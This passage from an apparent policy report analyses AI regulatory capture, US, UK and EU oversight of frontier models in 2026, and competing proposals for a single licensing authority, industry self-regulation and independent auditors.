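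In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 27 "mechanisms" of capture into five groups and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They counted 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, and companies disregarding existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles.

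The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. The coding also took a lot of judgment. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have settled them differently.

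Many of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture on Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do has not necessarily changed any regulator's policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat its extent as an emergency. Their list is useful for knowing what to look for, but the counts do not support calling the extent of capture an emergency.

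Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. US agencies often publish a proposal or a question and invite written comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 of these notices about AI and used language models to extract the sources cited. Businesses cited less than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

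Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. The number of citations is a poor measure of an information advantage, because a developer may tell officials about unpublished tests that nobody else knows about without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues did not measure what regulators did with the comments, so their study cannot show that the industry helped to cause a shift in policy, as Carpenter and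 Moss require.

### Reviewing models in 2026

American oversight of frontier models began in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies and the Commerce Department created a small institute to test models with the developers' consent. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and also assigned it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. This gave it a mild form of dual mandate, because it had to test the products of companies it was also supposed to defend abroad.

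In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that officials worried the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve more customers and the US government at the same time. The government therefore had its own interest in who else got access, because it wanted to use the model itself.

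No law authorised the White House to block a model, and the White House had set no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused the request, but its relations with the government were already bad. A company also has little to challenge in court when the government has only made a request. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that private companies should not decide alone how to release such a model, but objected to officials making up the rules as they went along.

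In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before their release. That month the Commerce Department also placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had agreed to lift by 1 July. The controls rested on a 2018 law that lets the department restrict exports of sensitive technology and exempts most of these decisions from the public procedures and court review that other agencies face. The department could act quickly against a dangerous model, but it did not have to publish a standard or give the company a hearing first. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, though probably not in time to affect the outcome.

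OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also came out later than planned. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not judge whether a delay was longer than safety required, or whether the government was treating rival developers the same. This makes it hard for outsiders to detect favouritism and for an honest official to disprove it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to have:

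1. internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons;
2. an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of its board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The Accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could cause trouble under competition law. North Carolina's dentists lost their immunity from that law because nobody outside their market supervised them, and the Accord doesn't provide for such a supervisor.

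In December the government met the companies to discuss next steps. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether the companies have kept the agreement.

Companies that hire their own auditors can reward lenient ones with more work, as the plants in Gujarat could. The terms of the auditors' access also matter. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced its first arrangement, under which staff from four research organisations would work inside it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group,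 as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, include some real protections. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its findings, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless Apollo establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The back-checkers in Gujarat, by contrast, did not need a plant's agreement to report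 their readings.

An auditor may also want more from a developer than a fee. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leaders are almost the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. The Center was leading a public campaign against Anthropic at the time, so its claim needs checking. But if it is even partly true, some of the people best qualified to audit Anthropic are not disinterested.

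### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and maintain America's global lead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, leads it. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

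Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members of the Super Intelligence Force, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, takes part from outside government. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) says the Force will also consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

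The Force must report to Trump within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, its charter directs it to consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, as well as the consequences of excessive regulation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objects that the Force has no lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

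Several members of the advisory body have other duties that give them an interest in the outcome. Hegseth and Michael work for a department that buys AI for the armed forces, and Ferguson's agency may have to bring cases against AI companies. An advisory body can reasonably include such people because it needs their knowledge, but they would be a poor choice to decide whether a particular company may release a model.

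The Justice Department has created a similar mixture of duties. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a task force, announced on 5 November, that organises the department's criminal and civil AI cases and advises on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they ask to open an investigation or bring charges. This should stop offices from working against one another, but it would also give the department's leaders an early chance to protect a favoured company or pursue one the White House dislikes.

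### The Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's renamed centre, would have to find the evidence for any of these bodies to act on. Its budget is $10 million a year, which Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Chris Fall became director after the White House removed Collin Burns in April, but Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that Fall had left by 21 July. The head of the parent institute has been doing the job as well as his own.

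The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account in October, in which three senior officials at the centre were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

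Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings for political reasons or to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions in public.

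Others think that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told the news site The Information, whose story Reuters relayed, that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. This is a serious argument, because a testing centre is not much use if no decision-maker listens to it. The FDIC had a similar problem with Washington Mutual, where it saw the trouble but could not make the bank's main supervisor act.

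The centre could have this kind of influence and still publish, however. Its staff could brief the White House and release the same findings without the dangerous details. If only the White House sees the results, nobody else can tell whether it acted on them, and the officials who wrote them have more reason to worry about reaching unwelcome conclusions. Secrecy could also have an innocent cause, such as losing the people who used to write the reports.

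The White House removed Cairncross in November, too soon to show how the new arrangement would work under him. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person familiar with the change as saying he lacked the credentials for the job, and reports that he had clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to oversee AI models. Clayton is running Cairncross's office until the Senate confirms a successor, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). If the reporting lines have not changed, Clayton, whose Force is meant to keep America ahead in AI, now also helps oversee the people who test American models.

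### The state as shareholder and customer

Proposals for public shares in AI companies range from the 5% that OpenAI has reportedly discussed to the 50% that Senator Sanders wants. If AI shifts income from workers to shareholders, public shares would return some of it to everyone. Ownership could also help the state learn more of what developers know, because a government-appointed director would see internal plans and test results that a regulator would have to demand.

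The government would have a conflict of interest if it both owned part of a company and decided whether to allow its models. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety, so a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion. If a ban on its newest model reduced the share price by a tenth, the government would lose $7.5 billion, or 750 times what it spends on CAISSI in a year. With a 50% stake, it would lose $75 billion.

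Owning shares in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favor that company over other developers. Corporation tax already gives the government a financial interest in every developer, but no reason to prefer one to another, because the tax falls on all companies. Sanders's plan covers all the large companies, so it would mostly avoid favoritism between them, but the government would still be tempted to be lenient with the whole industry.

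The conflict of interest also depends on the terms of ownership. The US government took its Intel shares without a board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most questions. It therefore has money at stake but little of the control that Sanders sees as the point of public ownership. Norway has managed the conflict better. Its government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor but leaves offshore safety to a separate authority, and the safety record under state ownership has been good. A fund like the one Lutnick proposed might partly separate ownership from regulation in the United States, but after *Slaughter* the president could still dismiss the heads of both the fund and the regulator.

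In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences from the Commerce Department. Like the Ohio mayor with his $12, the government earns money only if it decides one way, in this case to approve the sale. The chips might have been safe to export, but the payment makes it harder to trust the decision.

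The government's role as a customer may already have influenced how it treats developers. In the spring, Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon put its AI to "all lawful uses". Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department had begun because Anthropic wanted tighter limits. Transformer reports that the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the dispute, and that Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive "an ideological lunatic". A department may choose its suppliers and has good reason to avoid one that could restrict how it uses a product. But Hobbes would have let Anthropic object to Hegseth judging its models.

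### Britain and the European Union

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has about $80 million a year, according to a comparison by the Associated Press, which lets it hire people who have worked at the leading developers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has also kept publishing, including a December 2025 report that drew on its tests of more than 30 models.

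The UK AI Safety Institute depends on developers' goodwill, because it tests their models by agreement and cannot block a release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not let it test models before release, months after promising access. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could give it less access next time, so the institute has a reason to be tactful. But a company also has less to gain from capturing a body that has no power to stop its releases.

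The British government's interests are similar to the American government's. The institute belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI investment. In July 2025 that department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in data centres and sharing security information with the institute. Ministers can also redirect the institute without legislation. When they renamed it, they announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has no more legal protection than CAISI, so Britain's advantage over the United States so far lies in funding, stability and publication.

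The EU's AI Office has powers that neither of the other bodies has. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A published law grants these powers and requires companies to cooperate.

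The AI Office oversees the largest AI developers and is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and plans to help raise €20 billion for very large computing centres. The EU's highest court requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent of governments, but the AI Office has no such separation from the rest of the Commission. The treaties do forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. The Commission also gains little from American developers' profits, so it may find it easier to be strict with them, much as the ECB was stricter than national supervisors. It has more reason to be gentle with European developers such as France's Mistral.

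Companies have tried to influence the European rules. Two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who helped to found Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have benefited it. Another said that 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models became weaker, until protections for human rights were optional. This is closer to evidence of capture than a count of meetings, because it describes a change in policy. To establish capture, one would still need to show that companies caused the change and that it harmed the public. The office has had its main powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how it uses them.

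### Captured, politicised or weak?

The strongest evidence is of weakness. CAISI has little money, no permanent director and no power to make developers hand over a model, and the 2026 reviews relied on requests, voluntary agreements and an export law. A weak agency can produce the same results as a captured one, since an agency that misses a dangerous flaw may have done so because it could not afford a second test or because it wanted to please the developer. More independence would not solve the lack of standard tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test whether they act safely, even on a task as simple as booking a flight.

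It is less clear that the industry caused the weakness. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and in September 2026 it called for binding national rules. The government offered a voluntary accord instead. If OpenAI had controlled the agency or the White House, it would presumably have received what it asked for.

Companies that ask for rules may expect to gain from them. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because their competitors would then have to spend money to catch up. A statement led by the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied [lawmakers] for self-serving regulation". Companies may also be insincere when they publicly ask for rules. Birhane and colleagues note that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined Andreessen Horowitz in setting up a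 political fund to support industry-friendly policies.

A rule can help the company that proposed it and still protect the public, so the company's motive does not determine whether the rule is good. The refusal of OpenAI's request also does not rule out capture by other companies. Investors and developers who prefer no binding rules got roughly what they wanted, and some of them had close ties to the White House. Carpenter and Moss's test would still require evidence that the efforts of these investors and developers, and not Trump's own dislike of regulation, accounted for much of the result.

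Political control is easier to document. The White House removed one director of the testing centre because it was concerned about his ties to Anthropic, and it has drawn the centre's staff closer to itself. It also restricted Anthropic's models while it was in a dispute with the company. This does not prove political capture, because nobody has shown that officials changed a finding or decided a case against the evidence. The restrictions on Anthropic may have been justified, and the government did lift the export controls. But the president could easily sway the centre's decisions, and the public would probably not find out.

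The most likely explanation is that the system is weak and under close political control. Industry influence is also plausible but harder to prove. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027 and could demand the centre's unpublished reports, which could help to test this explanation. If they contain serious findings about a company's models, Congress could ask who decided to withhold the reports and whether the company had requested it. If there are no finished reports, the centre may have had too few people to write them.

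## Proposals for a single authority over frontier AI

After a year of improvised reviews, American politicians and AI companies have proposed permanent ways to decide which frontier models developers may release. The proposals range from a cabinet department that would approve advanced models one by one to a standards body funded by the companies it tests. None had become law by the start of December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and Trump will still be able to veto them.

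### Five proposals

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, this Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve qualifying models before release, and could order a dangerous one disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. A board of experts would advise the department. The loose definition of superintelligence would give the department a lot of discretion over what the law prohibits.

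The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead let developers release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce stopped them. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records as introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously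 injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

The Secretary could stop a model as follows:

1. He makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
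3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. This lasts 90 days, and he can renew it if he makes a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until then, the courts can hear only constitutional claims.

A new Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would write the rules and license the verifiers. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before stopping a model but could ignore the advice. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

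Anthropic would give the Commerce Department less power. The company has shared a private draft bill with members of Congress, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and every other agency would lose the power to suspend one. The thresholds for harm are about the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

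Anthropic has an obvious stake in requiring a judge, since the department stopped two of Anthropic's models in June without one. The requirement is still a serious safeguard, because a federal judge has life tenure and is less exposed to pressure from companies and presidents than any other decision-maker in these proposals. But the judge would hear only the cases the department chose to bring. The draft also seems more cautious about government power than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in July, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release immediately.

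Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the bill would legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

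Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that an industry-funded body test frontier models. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that affect national security, and could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis does not explain who would appoint or dismiss the board, or how a company could appeal.

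| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Who pays | Who can dismiss the head | Where the expertise comes from | Who can challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Department of AI** | The department | Not stated | The President | Its own staff and an expert advisory board | Not stated |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The Secretary of Commerce | Developers pay auditors, verifiers and a registration fee | The President | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | The developer, in court after a final order |
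| **Anthropic's draft** | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not stated | The President, but he cannot dismiss the judge | Evaluators registered with Commerce | The developer, before the judge |
| **Senate draft** | The government, with details undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The developer, in federal court |
| **Hassabis's body** | The body, once its tests are compulsory | Mostly the industry | Not stated | Its own staff, federal agencies and national laboratories | Not stated |

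The proposals also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. If a model needs approval, it stays off the market until the department acts, so a government hostile to a company can hurt it by delaying. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a model can be released unless the department acts, so a company that has won over the Secretary only needs him to do nothing. Under Hassabis's proposal, inaction would begin to block releases once the body's tests became compulsory.

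Trahan's bill has moved furthest. It had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The Sanders and Casar bill remained in committee. Thune and Cruz, two of the three Senate negotiators, will be in the minority from January.

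Hassabis had hoped to have his proposed watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised him. The White House was reviewing a similar plan in July, but the Accord that Trump and the companies signed in September left each company to hire its own auditor.

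### The case for one authority

Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for developers. A single authority could put those it managed to hire on one team. If Congress split a budget as small as CAISI's $10 million evenly among five bodies, each would have $2 million, which might pay for only a few people at the salaries developers offer. They would also compete to hire the same people. A larger budget would weaken this argument, since Britain's institute has shown that a public body with enough money can recruit from the leading companies.

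A regulator of frontier AI would also hold dangerous secrets, such as ways round a model's safeguards. If each body with access had a 2% chance of a serious leak every year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one body and almost 10% with five. However, a leak from a single body could expose every developer's secrets at once, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such a body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Separate bodies would be safer if each held only what it needed for its own tests.

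Speed matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies. One official with clear authority can act within hours, while five agencies might still be disputing which of them is responsible. This is a good argument for letting one office impose a short emergency stop, but a weaker one for giving that office the final decision, since the emergency is over once the release is on hold.

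With one authority, the public also knows whom to blame. Washington Mutual's two bank regulators could each blame the other. But this helps only if outsiders can learn what the authority knew. If it keeps its test results secret, it can claim that it had no warning.

### The case against one authority

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June shows how a single office can decide without a second opinion. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) criticises the department for using a rarely invoked power and citing an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told members of Congress that such orders do not necessarily go through the interagency review that a licence would.

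The standard for lifting the order also seems to have changed. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Two weeks later the department partly restored access to Mythos 5. The officials may have learned something in the meantime, or the first demand may have been a bargaining position. A second agency with its own testers could have helped to show which explanation was right.

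The FRONTIER Act would make such an episode harder to repeat because it requires written reasons, time limits and a hearing. But the Secretary would either hold the hearing himself or choose the officer who does, and he could dismiss an Under Secretary whose advice he disliked. The developer would therefore get fairer treatment than it received in June, but the bill adds no decision-maker who is independent of the Secretary.

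A single authority also gives companies one place to lobby. The Commerce Department has already faced suspicions about the chipmaker Nvidia's influence. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the department's agents had spent months investigating suspected smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and officials may pass a case to prosecutors because they take it seriously. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

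None of this proves that the department did Nvidia a favour. But if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, companies would know that they could prevent an emergency order by persuading one cabinet member. They would not have to convince him that the model was safe, because he could decline to issue the order for other reasons, and a court would then have no order to review.

The separate department that Sanders and Casar want would free the regulator from Commerce's duty to promote American business, but not from the White House. A multimember commission would have the same problem after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since the President could dismiss all its members. Congress can make it harder for a president to use the authority against a company, for example by requiring a judge's approval, but it has fewer ways to stop him from using the authority to protect one.

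### Should AI have its own FINRA?

Mark Thomas, a law student at Harvard, made the most detailed argument for an industry body before Hassabis published his. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that a company that tests for longer releases its model later and loses customers, so each has a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer that nobody did. Companies risk breaking competition law if they agree on stricter standards among themselves, but an industry body created by statute could legally bind them all to the same rules.

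Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new federal agency and require large developers to join an industry body supervised by the agency. He suggests building this body on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that he says includes every major frontier developer except xAI. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Members' fees would pay for staff at market salaries. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and the agency would have a period in which to suspend them. The agency would also have the final say on rules and penalties.

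Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could work but worry about who pays for it. Nguyen and Duffy are at the Council on Foreign Relations and Tabassi is at the Brookings Institution, both think tanks. They compare an industry-funded tester to the rating agencies paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and fear that public members of the board may come to side with the industry. They also doubt that foreign governments would trust an American body funded by American companies, or that a certificate for one version of a model means much when developers keep changing the model.

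The proposal would therefore separate three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the tests. For example, the security researchers at RAND could work with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Any agreement would tie several years of company funding to several years of access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

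Funding from outside the industry would make it harder for a company to buy a lenient standard. But the obvious sources are the government, which has interests of its own, and philanthropists, some of whom made their fortunes in AI. Tying funding to access helps only if the agreement continues after a bad result, and a company could refuse to renew it unless the law required access.

Thomas concedes that the industry might capture its own regulator, but replies that any system faces this danger and that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. An industry body, he says, would make them argue their case in a formal process that outsiders could watch. He also thinks that a dozen members would be easier to supervise than FINRA's 3,000, and that compliance costs would not keep out newcomers, who already need billions of dollars for computing.

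His point about newcomers is fair as far as money goes, but a delay might hurt a new company more than an established one. Having only a dozen members has disadvantages as well as advantages. Losing one stockbroker's fees makes little difference to FINRA, whereas an AI body might get a fifth of its budget from a single company. Each member would also vote on rules for its direct competitors, as North Carolina's dentists did. Members could be too strict with a rival whose model was ahead of theirs, and too lenient about dangers that all their models shared.

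Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the opposite problem, that the government will gradually take over. Congress let stock exchanges largely regulate themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later in the 1930s, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation then proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to review many more of the exchanges' rules and decisions. Frazier thinks an AI body able to keep a model worth billions off the market would come under the same close control.

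He would create several smaller bodies and attach each to an agency that knows the subject. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. CAISSI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for all the testers. Private bodies could test and advise, but only a government agency could block a release, or at least one would have to review any decision to block it first.

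Frazier's plan uses expertise that the government already has, and his rule about blocking releases is sensible whichever body does the testing. But a general-purpose model can help with hacking, biology and much else, so a developer might need to satisfy all the agencies at once. No existing agency specialises in AI systems that escape human control. The President can also dismiss the heads of all the agencies involved.

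### Licensed private auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses and pays both its annual auditor and its verifier. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. Verifiers need a licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix. Verifiers must send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.

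These rules are stronger than those Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under before the experiment there, but a verifier that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to please the company. Only a few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could put a verifier out of business. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model causes a catastrophe, which may encourage good organisations to apply but removes a reason to be careful.

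Congress could instead charge the developers a levy and have the Under Secretary assign verifiers at random. A company would then have no way to reward a lenient verifier. Random assignment would also make it harder for the Under Secretary to send a friendly verifier to a favoured company, though the official would still influence which organisations got licences.

California's SB 813 would have made verification voluntary. In the version pending in April 2026, as Thomas describes it, a state commission would license verification organisations, and companies they approved would get some protection from lawsuits. A developer would choose whether to take part, and so presumably which organisation to hire and pay. This could produce the competition in laxity that Burns complained about among bank regulators, because developers could get legal protection most easily from the least demanding verifier.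 The commission would have to notice that verifier's laxity and withdraw its licence.

Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. The register could have helped expose dishonest auditors, but companies would still have chosen and paid their own auditors, so they could have picked the most accommodating of the honest ones.

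### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An auditor who visits once a year sees a finished model and the records the company has kept. An evaluator who works inside the company could watch a model during training, hear engineers' concerns, and learn of dangers in models the company uses only internally. But the evaluators now working inside OpenAI do so at its invitation and on terms it agreed to. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside testers generally get access one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement.

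The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors are a better model. They work at the plant every day, but the government employs them and the owner cannot remove them. They may still come to share the company's outlook, so an AI regulator could move its inspectors between developers every year or two. Inspectors could then also compare how companies handle the same problem, though developers would worry about them carrying secrets to rivals.

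The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to give verifiers some of this access, including access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifiers would assess internal use as well as public releases, and the report would have to describe any restrictions the company placed on their access. Verifiers would not have to keep anyone on site, so they might still learn of a problem only after asking the right question.

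### A separate testing institute

The government could also employ testers itself and keep them separate from the officials who decide on releases. The testers would then have no decision of their own to defend, and the regulator could not claim that nobody had warned it of a danger. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but leaves the rules to the Federal Aviation Administration, so the Board can criticise the regulator's work as well as the airline's.

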